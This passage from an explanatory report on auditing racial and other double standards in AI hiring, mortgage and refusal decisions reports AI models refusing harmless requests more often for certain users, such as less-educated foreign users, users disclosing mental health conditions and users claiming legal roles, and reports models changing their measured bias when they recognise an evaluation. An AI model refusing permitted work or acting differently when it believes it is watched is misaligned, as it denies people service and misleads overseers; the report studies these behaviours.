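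The margins were the gaps Lukk had published, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. For hiring ratings, the upper bound on the difference was 0.084 points, which narrowly excludes an advantage as large as the one Lukk reported.

The first set of hiring rankings was too small to rule out a meaningful difference. After seeing that result, the researchers collected four times as many additional rankings. The combined set gave a standard error of 0.027 positions and a range from −0.036 to 0.052, which is inside the margin. The researchers did not collect additional lending or triage rankings. The smallest differences those rankings could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so a penalty of 0.067 in either domain could go unnoticed.

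Even in hiring, the exclusion applies only to the comparison between Black and white applicants. But the margin of 0.067 came from Lukk's result for Asian claimants, and Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. The new study reports no equally tight bound for Asian applicants.

Names may also have had little room to affect the rankings, because each disguised ranking mixed applications of four levels of quality, and qualifications alone could have settled most of the order. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that eleven models prioritising emergency calls showed bias when the seriousness of an incident was ambiguous, but that the bias largely disappeared when it was clear. Planting a disparity in finished rankings can't reveal this problem, because it tests the statistical analysis and not the choice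 of applications.

Vohra and Ravikiran also gave their five models Lukk's original appeals. As in Lukk's study, the models rated Black claimants higher and ranked Asian claimants lower, but both differences could be due to chance. It is therefore unclear whether the reversal is specific to charity appeals or too small to detect reliably.

### The advantage of being listed first

Applicants listed first in a disguised ranking gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic difference in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. Listing order mattered about as much as any demographic difference, but the estimates are too uncertain to say it mattered more.

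Other studies found order effects too. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, asked 20 models to choose between two people for benefits such as a promotion or a mortgage, and most models tended to prefer whoever came first. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, found that when models selected from a fixed set of answers, swapping the order of the options changed 0% to 73% of choices, depending on the model. The problem may be worse for long shortlists, because *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models' selections shifted towards the start of the list as the number of options grew.

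An order effect doesn't favour any group if the order is random. But an employer that lists applicants alphabetically could put some ethnic groups at a disadvantage, because their surnames are distributed differently across the alphabet. An audit that randomises the order would miss this.

Random order could also help an auditor find marginal applicants. If being listed first raises everyone's chance of selection, it works like assignment to a lenient loan examiner. The auditor could estimate the success rate of the extra people selected from the difference in how many applicants succeed at the job when listed first and when listed last. With an effect as small as 0.11 positions, the estimate would require a very large number of decisions.

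### Why tied rankings are uninformative

Some of the rankings contained one application under four names, each suggesting a different race. The models tied all four applicants every time. The instructions allowed equal ranks for applicants who deserved equal priority, as four identical applications plainly do, so these ties can't show whether a name would affect which of two applicants ranked higher when their applications were close but not identical.

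A tie isn't evidence of a hidden preference either. Lukk suggested that models split money equally because they recognised that they were being tested for bias. Vohra and Ravikiran added a control in which the four applications differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby. The models also tied these every time, but they never tied applications that differed in quality.

Lukk's ranking prompt did not allow ties, so models had to rank one identical appeal above another. Vohra and Ravikiran think this could explain part of the reversal. It probably doesn't explain much, because the penalty for Asian claimants was larger in Lukk's disguised rankings (0.075 positions) than in the transparent ones (0.050), and models almost never tried to tie the disguised appeals.

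### Whether the models recognised the audit

To find out whether the models recognised the audit, the researchers showed each model its own earlier request in a new session and asked what the request was for. They put the question in two ways. One was multiple choice, with a test of fairness or bias among the options, and the other let the model answer in its own words. The table shows how often the models identified a fairness or bias test:

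| Request | Multiple choice | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| Same application, names of different races | 100% | 89% |
| Same application, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names of different races | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, names of the same race and sex | 74% | 5% |

The last row is a placebo, since those requests contained no racial or gender contrast to recognise. The models still chose the fairness option 74% of the time, so the multiple-choice question suggested the answer. Responses to the open question indicate that models readily recognise the transparent test but seldom the disguised one. The scoring may have missed some cases, because the researchers scored these responses by keyword.

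Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, also found that a model's measured ability to recognise tests depends on the question asked. They asked twelve models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models would score the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, but a question that worked well for one model could work poorly for another. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found a similar problem with a classifier trained to detect tests from the internal activations of one small model. When ordinary user requests were rewritten in the style of a benchmark, the classifier labelled 94.5% of them as tests.

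Recognizing a bias test matters only if it changes the model's decisions, and some evidence suggests it can. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced their bias on one task. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found that making a prompt look more like a test of gender bias often shifted the measured bias and sometimes reversed it. But recognition probably doesn't explain the small differences in the three-format study. The study's main results came from the single-application and disguised-ranking formats. In their own words, the models never described the first as a bias test and rarely described the second as one.

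### A threshold belongs to a model, a prompt, a format and a task

An auditor who estimates a threshold should attach it to the full configuration that produced it:

$$t_g = t_g(\text{model}, \text{prompt}, \text{format}, \text{task})$$

The format matters even if an agent's risk estimates are perfectly stable. Suppose an agent shortlists two of four applicants, and one of them has a 70% chance of doing the job well. She makes the shortlist if the others have chances of 80%, 60% and 50%, but not if they have chances of 90%, 80% and 50%. The threshold in a ranking depends on the other applicants, so an auditor can't reuse one estimated from yes-or-no decisions.

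Prompts can change the double standard itself. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models résumés and instructions to avoid bias, and found almost no racial or gender gap in interview rates. When they added a description of the company, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. If the models' estimates of applicants follow a bell curve, a stricter cut-off alone should shrink the gap, because fewer applicants are close to a 10% cut-off than to a 50% one.

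In the three-format study, having the models submit answers through a software function made no clear difference, and neither did rewording the instructions. Rewording at first seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points, but the researchers had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the effect fell to 0.01 points.

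Thresholds can also change over time. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested whether models favoured start-up founders from elite universities. Of four models audited in September 2025, only one was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. Its preference had shrunk by about a fifth. The replacements for the other three had the same preference, but its size differed.

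The three-format results don't cover newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, so they can't replace an audit of those models. Most of the tests also had reasoning switched off. When the researchers switched it on for two models, the advantage for Black applicants in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. The same limits apply to the fourteen-model résumé audit and to thresholds measured in credit-score points.

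### Observing real decisions

Records of real decisions avoid many of these problems. They reflect the employer's actual prompt, the order of applicants and the number close to the threshold. Real applications also contain more signs of group membership than a name. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), an audit set in Singapore, tested 18 models and found that they could infer ethnicity and gender from languages and hobbies on anonymised résumés, and that outcomes differed between groups.

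Real applicants differ in more than their group, which is why Gaebler and colleagues swapped the names on real teachers' applications. Outcome data can help, but they bring back the problems of infra-marginality and selective labels. Staged tests are not always misleading. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a strong correlation between bias measured on synthetic text and bias measured on real text, although this is weaker evidence about decisions on job applicants.

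An employer could combine the two approaches by sending each real application to its agent twice, once as written and once with a different name, and acting only on the answer to the original. Any consistent difference would be due to the name, and the applicants near the threshold would be real. Each request would also look like ordinary work, because the agent would never receive the two versions together.

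## Mortgage applications given to language models: measuring the credit-score threshold directly

Sending an agent the same application under two names shows whether the name matters, but not how much stronger one applicant's file would have to be to get the same answer. This is easier to measure with a mortgage application because it usually contains a credit score, which summarises how reliably someone has handled debt. US scores typically run from 300 to 850, and higher is better. An auditor can hold the rest of the file fixed, raise the score step by step, and find where the agent starts to approve. Repeating this with a different name or race on the file gives a second score. The difference between the two scores is the gap between the thresholds.

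This would be hard to do with a human loan officer, who would soon notice the same file coming back, but a language model can evaluate each copy in a new session. If its answer changes only once as the score rises, ten requests are enough to find one file's threshold to within a point, because each request halves the remaining range.

### From approval odds to credit-score points

Models often approve more gradually than this, so researchers fit a curve to many answers:

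$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{approve})}{\Pr(\text{refuse})} = a + b \times \text{score} + c \times \text{group}$$

Here "group" is 1 for Black applicants and 0 for white ones. Each extra point on the credit score adds $b$ to the log-odds of approval, and being Black changes them by $c$. A Black applicant with $\Delta$ extra points has the same odds as a white applicant when $b\Delta + c = 0$, so the gap in required score is

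$$\Delta = -\frac{c}{b}$$

If $b = 0.02$ and $c = -0.6$, the gap is $0.6 / 0.02$, or 30 points. Suppose also that $a = -13$, so that white applicants have an even chance at 650:

| Credit score | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Gap in approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 | 50% | 35% | 15 points |
| 700 | 73% | 60% | 13 points |
| 800 | 95% | 92% | 4 points |

The gap in approvals shrinks as applicants move away from the threshold, but the gap in required score stays at 30 points. Unlike the callback gaps in the hiring audits, the score gap doesn't depend on how many applicants are borderline. However, the formula assumes that a credit-score point counts equally for both groups.

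In an early audit, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) wrote 70 yes-or-no questions about people, including several on loans and mortgages, and calculated how race, sex and age changed the log-odds that Claude 2 would answer yes. Its answers favoured women and non-white people and disfavoured older people. These estimates correspond to $c$, but the researchers did not vary a credit score, so they had no $b$ to convert them into points.

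### GPT-4 Turbo and the 120-point gap

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, one for each combination of race label (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and what interest rate to offer.

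The model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than white applicants with identical files. Raising the credit score by 61 points, one standard deviation in the experiment, increased approvals by 4.3 percentage points. A Black applicant would therefore need a score about 120 points higher for the same chance of approval. The model also quoted Black applicants an interest rate 0.35 percentage points higher, equivalent to about 30 credit-score points.

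A later version of the study, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025), gives results for eight models available in April 2024. The last two columns of the table apply the same calculation to the published regressions and show how many extra credit-score points a Black applicant would need:

| Model | Approved (white, Black) | For equal approval | For an equal interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
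| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74%, 42% | 67 | 32 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90%, 82% | 37 | 26 |
| GPT-4 | 87%, 87% | no clear gap | 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96%, 87% | 120 | 31 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97%, 96% | 75 | 16 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84%, 74% | 47 | 17 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100%, 100% | approved everyone | 14 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99%, 99% | no clear gap | 34 |

The 2023 version of GPT-3.5 had by far the largest gap in approvals, but GPT-4 Turbo had the largest gap in required credit score. GPT-4 Turbo approved nearly everyone, so few applicants were close enough to its threshold for race to change the decision. The figure for Claude 3 Opus leaves out many Black applicants, because the model answered only 74% of requests about them but nearly all requests about white applicants. A lender would have to handle the unanswered applications another way, and any delay would mostly affect Black applicants.

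The direction of GPT-4 Turbo's gap is much more certain than its size. Fitting the log-odds formula gives 122 points, close to the straight-line figure, but both figures assume that the credit score matters equally for both races. When Bowen and colleagues let its effect differ, 61 extra points raised the approval rate by 6.7 percentage points for Black applicants and 1.9 for white ones. By those estimates, a Black applicant would need about 77 extra points to match a white applicant with a score of 715. The experiment also used only three scores, and 120 points is most of the range between the lowest and the highest, so testing more scores, closer together, would give a more reliable estimate.

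The researchers found larger gaps in approval for applicants with low credit scores, high debts or small deposits, and concluded that the model penalised risky Black applicants most. Much of this pattern in approvals could arise because risky applicants are closer to the threshold, so the same shift changes more of the model's decisions about them. In the log-odds version, most of the extra penalties are too small to distinguish from zero. The gap in interest rates also grew as credit scores fell, and closeness to an approval threshold can't explain that.

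The same model has a gap of 120 points for approvals but only 30 for interest rates. If the word "Black" simply made the model underestimate an applicant's creditworthiness, we would expect both answers to change as though the credit score had fallen by the same amount. The difference suggests that the label affects the two decisions separately, but this conclusion is tentative because the 120-point figure is uncertain.

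### Names, cities and a corrective prompt

Lenders are unlikely to tell an agent an applicant's race, so Bowen and colleagues also tested less direct signs of it. When they replaced the race label with distinctively Black or white names, the gap in approvals fell to 1.3 percentage points, equivalent to about 15 credit-score points, and the gap in interest rates fell to 0.10 percentage points, equivalent to about 8. Changing the applicant's city from the one with the state's smallest Black share of residents to the one with the largest raised the interest rate by 0.06 percentage points but had no clear effect on approvals.

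Instructing GPT-4 Turbo to use no bias in each decision eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. A second instruction, to comply with fair-lending law, reduced the approval gap less, from 8.5 to 2.4 percentage points, and about two-thirds of that reduction came from approving fewer white applicants. It also raised the average interest rate for both groups. An auditor who looked only at the gaps would miss both effects.

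When the researchers repeated the experiment three months later, again without a corrective instruction, the gap in approvals had grown to 13.5 percentage points. But the effect of the credit score had grown too, so the gap in required score had hardly changed, at about 127 points.

### Interest rates from five open models

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, used models that anyone can download so they could examine the models' internal workings as well as their answers. In their simplest test, they gave a model only an applicant's race and credit score, and varied the score from 500 to 850. Mistral v0.3 quoted Black applicants higher interest rates than white applicants at low scores, but it was also more confident about approving them. Auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which group the model favoured, depending on whether they tested only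 approvals or only interest rates.

For a more realistic test, the researchers simulated 197 mortgage applicants whose finances resembled those of real applicants in 2019. The table shows how much more the models charged Black applicants on average, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). For the last column, they replaced race with either Howard University, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young University, where fewer than 1% of students identify as Black.

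| Model | Credit score and race only | Full financial profile and race | Full financial profile and university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 12 |

When given the full profile and race, every model charged Black applicants more. Four of the five gaps were larger than the 6.5 basis points that a 2022 study found among human lenders after adjusting for similar information. But Command R had charged Black applicants almost one percentage point less when it was given only their credit score, so its gap depended heavily on the other information in the file. The university results are harder to interpret, because Brigham Young is also a religious university and a model may associate the two universities with different careers.

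The treatment was also uneven in a way the averages don't show. Llama 3.1 70B quoted the same rate to both versions of an applicant in 83% of cases. Its average gap of 32 basis points came from the other 17%, where the difference averaged nearly 2 percentage points.

Cook and Kazinnik doubt that instructions such as "use no bias" remove the cause of a gap, and propose changing the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They compared the activations for sentences that differed only in the applicant's race, extracted the direction of the difference, and shifted the model's activations along it while the model evaluated an application. This reduced the average size of the interest-rate differences by about a third across their tests, and by about 70% in the best cases.

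The researchers chose the push strength that worked best on the same 197 applicants, so the method may work less well on new ones. They also applied the push to only one race's applications at a time. A lender that did this would have to know or guess each applicant's race and process applications differently based on it, which is itself a form of disparate treatment.

### Equal approvals, different activations

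In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found no racial gap in the mortgage decisions they tested. The two Bank of England researchers created 1,500 pairs of applications, identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. The pairs covered 20 ranges of credit scores and varied in income, loan size, deposit and county. The main model, Google's Gemma-3-12B, had to answer "approve" or "deny".

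The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Only 22 pairs received different answers, 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name. The true gap in favour of white names could be as large as about 0.75 percentage points, but these counts rule out one as large as GPT-4 Turbo's 1.3 points. The researchers also measured how strongly the model leaned towards approval in each case, and found no clear difference between names at any level of credit score. This is better evidence of equal thresholds than the approvals alone, because it would reveal a small effect of the name even where the answer didn't change. Two other models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, also treated the names equally.

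Inside Gemma, however, the average difference between the activations for Black and white names grew from layer to layer, from close to zero at the start to about 1,200 in the second-last layer. That was still only about 1% of the size of the activations, and the difference nearly disappeared in the last layer.

To test whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to the activations in the middle layers. Pushing 32 approved applications with white names towards the Black average turned almost all of them into denials. Pushing approved applications with Black names towards the white average changed few decisions. The pattern was reversed in Qwen2.5, where applications with Black names were easier to turn into denials.

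Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditing a model's answers isn't enough, because a model that answers fairly may still contain associations that a change to the model or its instructions might bring out. That is a good reason to repeat an audit after every such change, but the result isn't evidence that Gemma applied a double standard to these applications, since the effect required a push many times larger than the difference a name makes. The opposite results for Qwen2.5 also count against the idea of a consistent hidden prejudice against Black applicants. As a control, the researchers used differences between names of the same race, which changed far fewer decisions. But those differences were also much smaller, so multiplying them by the same factors gave a weaker push.

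### Whether newer models still show gaps

Newer evidence on approvals does not show the consistent penalty for Black applicants that Bowen and colleagues found in 2024. Gemma-3 treated applicants equally, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no racial gap in lending that remained after correction in five models from 2026. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 favoured minority applicants by 6 percentage points in a test with 1,490 loan applications. The model mentioned ethnicity in its reasoning in only 1.7% of cases. In one example, a janitor with a credit score of 567 reported an income of $156,564, and the model questioned that income for only one of the two ethnicities.

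This example shows why reading an agent's explanations is a poor substitute for varying its inputs. Doubting a janitor's six-figure income is reasonable, so a reviewer who saw only one version of the file would have no reason to object.

Approvals may have become more equal since 2024, but it is too early to say the same of loan terms. In 2024, all eight models gave Black applicants higher interest rates, including the models with no clear gap in approvals, and none of the newer studies asked for an interest rate. The newer studies also differ in how they signalled race. The Gemma-3 study gave the model only names, which had a much weaker effect on GPT-4 Turbo than an explicit label, while the Claude Sonnet 4 study gave the model the applicant's ethnicity.

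### Credit-score points are not repayment probabilities

An agent may require different credit scores from different groups while requiring the same probability of repayment, because the same score can mean a different risk for each group, as with the hospital's cut-off. The auditor therefore also needs to know how often members of each group repay at the score the agent requires of them.

Suppose the agent requires a score of 650 from white applicants and 680 from Black applicants, as in the first example. White borrowers with a score of 650 repay 90% of the time, and each extra point adds 0.01 to the log-odds of repayment for both groups. Whether the agent has a double standard then depends on how Black borrowers repay compared with white borrowers who have the same score:

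| Black borrowers' log-odds of repayment at the same score | Repayment by Black borrowers at 680 | Double standard in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 higher | 94% | against Black applicants |
| equal | 92% | against Black applicants |
| 0.3 lower | 90% | none |
| 0.6 lower | 87% | against white applicants |

In the third row, the 30 extra points exactly offset the difference in repayment, so the gap reflects accurate statistical discrimination and not a double standard. It would still be disparate treatment, so a gap in required score can support a legal claim even when the risk thresholds are equal.

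Thresholds can also be unequal when the required scores are equal. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) examined the interest rates charged by a financial technology company. Among borrowers of the same true risk, Black borrowers paid lower rates on average than others, and women paid higher rates than men. The study also cites research on high-risk lending which found that credit scores overstate the chance that women will default. In that market, an agent that applied one credit-score cut-off to men and women would hold women to a stricter standard of true risk. The company could reduce the errors in its predictions by including race and sex, but the study notes that US law forbids this.

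To convert score thresholds into risk thresholds, an auditor needs repayment records for borrowers from each group whose scores are close to that group's threshold. The records must include the rest of each borrower's file, because a score of 680 may indicate a different risk for someone with heavy debts. They must also cover similar loans at similar interest rates, since a higher rate can make a loan harder to repay. In the example, reliably telling a repayment rate of 92% from one of 90% would take roughly 2,200 borrowers near the threshold in each group.

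### One audit with real repayment records

Of these audits, only the one by Bowen and colleagues used real repayment outcomes. Public US mortgage records include borrowers' race but not their credit scores or later payments. Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from lenders, publishes scores and payments. The researchers matched the two sources on details such as the loan amount, interest rate and location and selected 1,000 loans from 2022. By September 2024, about 10% of the borrowers had been at least 30 days late with a payment.

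The researchers found no significant difference in late payments between Black and white borrowers, before or after adjusting for credit score, debts and deposit. GPT-4 Turbo then suggested an interest rate for each loan. Its rates showed no clear racial gap after the same adjustment when the researchers withheld the borrower's race, but when they disclosed it, the model suggested rates 43 basis points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers of similar credit quality. The researchers concluded that the higher rates did not appear to maximise profit, because late payments did not differ significantly by race.

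The data are too limited to establish that. Judging by the margin of error, probably only about 50 of the 1,000 borrowers were Black. After adjustment, their rate of late payment could have been from about 11 percentage points lower than that of white borrowers to 6 points higher. A difference of 6 points would be large when the average is 10%, and might justify a higher interest rate on financial grounds. Being 30 days late is also an imperfect measure of a lender's losses, since many borrowers catch up.

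The comparison also can't show the model's approval threshold in terms of risk, because real lenders had already approved all 1,000 loans. In the example with thresholds of 650 and 680, the most informative cases would be Black applicants with scores between the two, whom the agent rejects but would approve if they were white. Data on whether they repay could come from a more lenient lender, or from a lender that approves a random sample of them despite the agent's advice.

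## Chat assistants' refusals: thresholds applied to users

Unlike a loan agent, which decides about people who apply to a bank, a chat assistant decides about the people typing to it. If someone asks what dose of a painkiller is lethal, the assistant can't tell whether that person is a nurse or is planning a poisoning. It has to answer or refuse based only on the request and whatever the user has disclosed.

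An auditor can treat a refusal like a police search. A request is harmful if answering it would help someone do damage. Its risk is the probability that it is harmful, and the assistant refuses requests whose risk is above some threshold. The decision rate is the share of a group's requests that the assistant refuses, and the outcome rate is the share of those refused requests that were harmful. As with searches, a double standard against a group means a lower threshold for that group. The robust outcome test indicates a double standard if the assistant refuses the group's requests more often than another group's and the refused requests are less often harmful.

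### Two experiments from 2024

Researchers first looked for such differences with a form of paired test that changed only the description of the user. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, had invented users introduce themselves to GPT-3.5 before asking for something sensitive. Some users asked for an argument for a political position:

| Position requested | Refused to conservative users | Refused to liberal users |
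|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 44% | 76% |
| Liberal | 68% | 40% |

The refusal rates averaged over both kinds of request are 56% and 58%, so an auditor who pooled the requests would find almost no difference. A harm threshold also explains the pattern poorly, because a liberal who asks for a conservative argument is not obviously more dangerous than a conservative who asks for one. The researchers attribute the pattern to sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user's apparent views.

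Other users asked for illegal or restricted information. GPT-3.5 refused women more often than men, and Asian Americans more often than other ethnic groups. It also refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers football team about 5% more often than fans of the Philadelphia Eagles. These results are less reliable than the political ones. When Li and colleagues compared two sets of biographies for users of the same race, refusals of restricted information differed significantly between the sets, so some of the gaps may come from the particular biographies. They also kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some trial users and not for others. These requests are near the threshold, which makes the test sensitive, but the gaps would be smaller for ordinary requests.

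Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, used 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The table shows how often each model declined to pick an answer:

| User | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| American, more education | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
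| American, less education | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Foreign, more education | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.60% |
| Foreign, less education | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Only Claude 3 Opus had a large gap in refusals, and only for users who were both foreign and less educated. It refused to tell a man from a Russian village which bombs release most of their energy as heat, but answered the same question when given no description of the user. Nearly all the questions were harmless, so risk can hardly justify the difference.

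Some of these refusals were unrelated to harm. In one, Claude declined because the terminology seemed too far from the user's life in a small village. A model of harm thresholds doesn't cover this kind of judgement about what a user can understand. The biographies were also close to caricature, which may have exaggerated the gap.

### Newer models

False refusals have become rarer in some model families. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, asked 16 open models to label texts as a person from a given group would. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1% of the time. Gemma's rate rose from under 0.2% in the first generation to 13% in one second-generation model. Averaged over the models and the two more sensitive tasks, the refusal rate was 14.7% for a Black persona, 12.3% for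 a white one and 4.2% for an able-bodied one. But the choice of model and task affected refusal rates more than the persona did. Because the models were imitating members of these groups, the results may not apply to users who belong to them.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, did describe the user. They asked Gemma-3-12B to complete Wikipedia sentences on sensitive topics. It failed to do so 7.5 percentage points more often for users who said they were Black than for users who said they were white. The gap almost disappeared when the instruction was in African American English and the user gave no biography. They call this a "dialect jailbreak", but most of the drop in evasions comes from removing the biography. Without a biography, Gemma evaded 116 requests in African American English and 95 in standard English, compared with 630 from users who said they were Black.

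Very few of these failures involved judgements about harm. Only 38 of the 1,743 were outright refusals, and users who said they were white received more of those than any other group. In the rest, Gemma avoided the task, for example by asking for the full prompt. Black users got worse service, but a lower harm threshold is an unlikely cause.

### Harmful and harmless versions of the same task

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) comes closest to an outcome test of refusals. The study gave AI agents 176 tasks in a harmful and a harmless version. Some users introduced themselves with a biography that mentioned their job, films and travel. Others added the sentence "I have a mental health condition."

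There were as many harmful tasks as harmless ones, so the published refusal rates also give the outcome rate, shown in the last column:

| Model and user | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Share of refused tasks that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, biography only | 94.9% | 38.1% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with disclosure | 95.5% | 46.0% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, biography only | 90.3% | 27.8% | 76% |
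| Claude Haiku 4.5, with disclosure | 92.0% | 32.4% | 74% |

Both models refused users with a mental health condition more often than other users, and a smaller share of the tasks they refused for these users were harmful. The robust outcome test therefore indicates a double standard against these users. Infra-marginality can't explain the result, because everyone submitted the same tasks.

Chance might explain it, however. The disclosure added only 14 refusals of harmless tasks for Opus and 8 for Haiku, and Yildirim reports that the effects of disclosure were modest and that not all of them remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. Other models showed a similar tendency on harmful tasks. GPT-5.2, for instance, refused 52.8% of them with the biography and 59.1% with the disclosure.

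The ordinary biography also raised Opus's refusals of harmless tasks, from 27.8% to 38.1%, a slightly larger increase than the disclosure then added. An auditor who compared users who disclosed a mental health condition with users who gave no biography would wrongly attribute the whole increase to the disclosure. In a small follow-up with three models, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic illness didn't consistently have the same effect as mentioning mental health.

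Yildirim suggests that models may treat the disclosure as a sign of vulnerability and apply stricter safeguards. Whether that is a double standard depends on whether the outcome includes harm to the user, since the same task could be riskier for someone who is unwell.

Newer flagship models still refuse harmless requests. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports refusal rates of 8.0% to 99.4% on five sets of medical questions. In two of the sets, refusals were concentrated in basic science. The study compared kinds of question, not kinds of user, so it can't show whether the model holds some users to a stricter standard than others.

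### When a user's explanation backfires

Several studies found that assistants refused more often when users gave a good reason for asking, although such a reason should make refusal less likely. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused cybersecurity defenders more often when the defenders said they were authorised. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on harmless requests about subjects such as violence and crime. Introducing the user as a defence lawyer or as counsel to a supreme court significantly increased refusals in three of the models. The fourth, Qwen 3, almost never refused.

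This could in principle be accurate statistical discrimination, because an assistant can't verify the claim and people with bad intentions can make it too. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds of harm after the claim} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{claim} \mid \text{harmful})}{\Pr(\text{claim} \mid \text{harmless})}$$

Suppose 10% of people with harmless requests say they are security professionals. If 40% of people with harmful requests also say so, the claim quadruples the odds that a request is harmful, and an assistant with a single threshold should refuse more of the people who make it. If only 5% of people with harmful requests say so, the claim halves the odds, and the assistant should refuse fewer.

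An experiment with harmless requests can't distinguish these cases. It measures how often the assistant refuses innocent users, and that rate can differ between groups even under a single accurate threshold, as Grossman and colleagues showed for bail.

The strongest evidence of a mistake comes from tests on public court judgments. Kucherenko and colleagues asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal rulings. Llama 3.1 refused 18.8% of the English versions when the user gave no introduction and 69.0% when the user claimed to work for a supreme court. Summarising a published judgment carries little risk whoever asks, so that claim could hardly justify so large an increase. The effect also varied by language. For the Swiss model Apertus, the claim raised refusals from 1.1% to 19.3% in French, but only from 0.8% to 2.5% in German.

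The same difficulty can arise with real requests from professionals. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) gave 20 models 610 conversations about mental health. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests written as if by clinicians. With so few refusals and no matched versions from other users, it's impossible to tell whether the clinical wording caused them.

### Why outcomes are hard to obtain

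Chat logs lack outcomes for nearly every user. When an assistant refuses a request, the developer doesn't learn what the user would have done with the answer. When it answers, any harm usually happens where the developer can't see it. By comparison, a police search shows whether the driver had contraband, and loan records lack outcomes only for the people the bank turned down.

Developers can ask people or other models to label refused requests as harmful or harmless, but the labels may share the assistant's bias. Suppose an assistant refuses 100 requests from each of two groups, and 40 of the first group's and 30 of the second's are truly harmful. The assistant has refused the second group on weaker grounds. If reviewers also mislabel ten of the second group's 70 harmless requests as harmful, both groups will appear to have an outcome rate of 40%, and the outcome test will show no difference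 between them.

Hiding the user's description from reviewers helps, and the model that scored task completion in Yildirim's study wasn't given it. But the wording of a request can still reveal the user's group. Haq and Saldías cite research in which automated detectors disproportionately flagged African American English as harmful. Hiding the description also removes legitimate context, such as the user being a nurse.

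Harmful requests are probably also much rarer in ordinary use than in Yildirim's experiment, where they made up half the tasks. If they made up 1%, Opus's refusal rates would imply that only 2.5% of the requests it refused from users with the ordinary biography were harmful, and 2.1% of those it refused from users who disclosed a condition. Reliably detecting that difference would take roughly 20,000 correctly labelled refusals from each group. It is more practical to send requests whose purpose is known, as Yildirim did, though the result then depends on which requests the auditor chooses.

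### Overturned appeals

If users can contest refusals, reviewers' decisions can serve as outcomes. A refusal that a reviewer overturns was probably a mistake, so a group with many overturned refusals may face a lower threshold for refusal. But reviewers see only the refusals that users choose to appeal, which may not be representative of all refusals.

Suppose an assistant refuses 100 requests from each of two groups, and 30 refusals in each are mistakes. Everyone in the first group appeals. Only 20 people in the second group do, mostly those with the clearest cases:

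| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 100 | 100 |
| Mistaken refusals | 30 | 30 |
| Appeals | 100 | 20 |
| Overturned | 30 | 15 |
| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 30% | 75% |
| Overturned, as a share of refusals | 30% | 15% |
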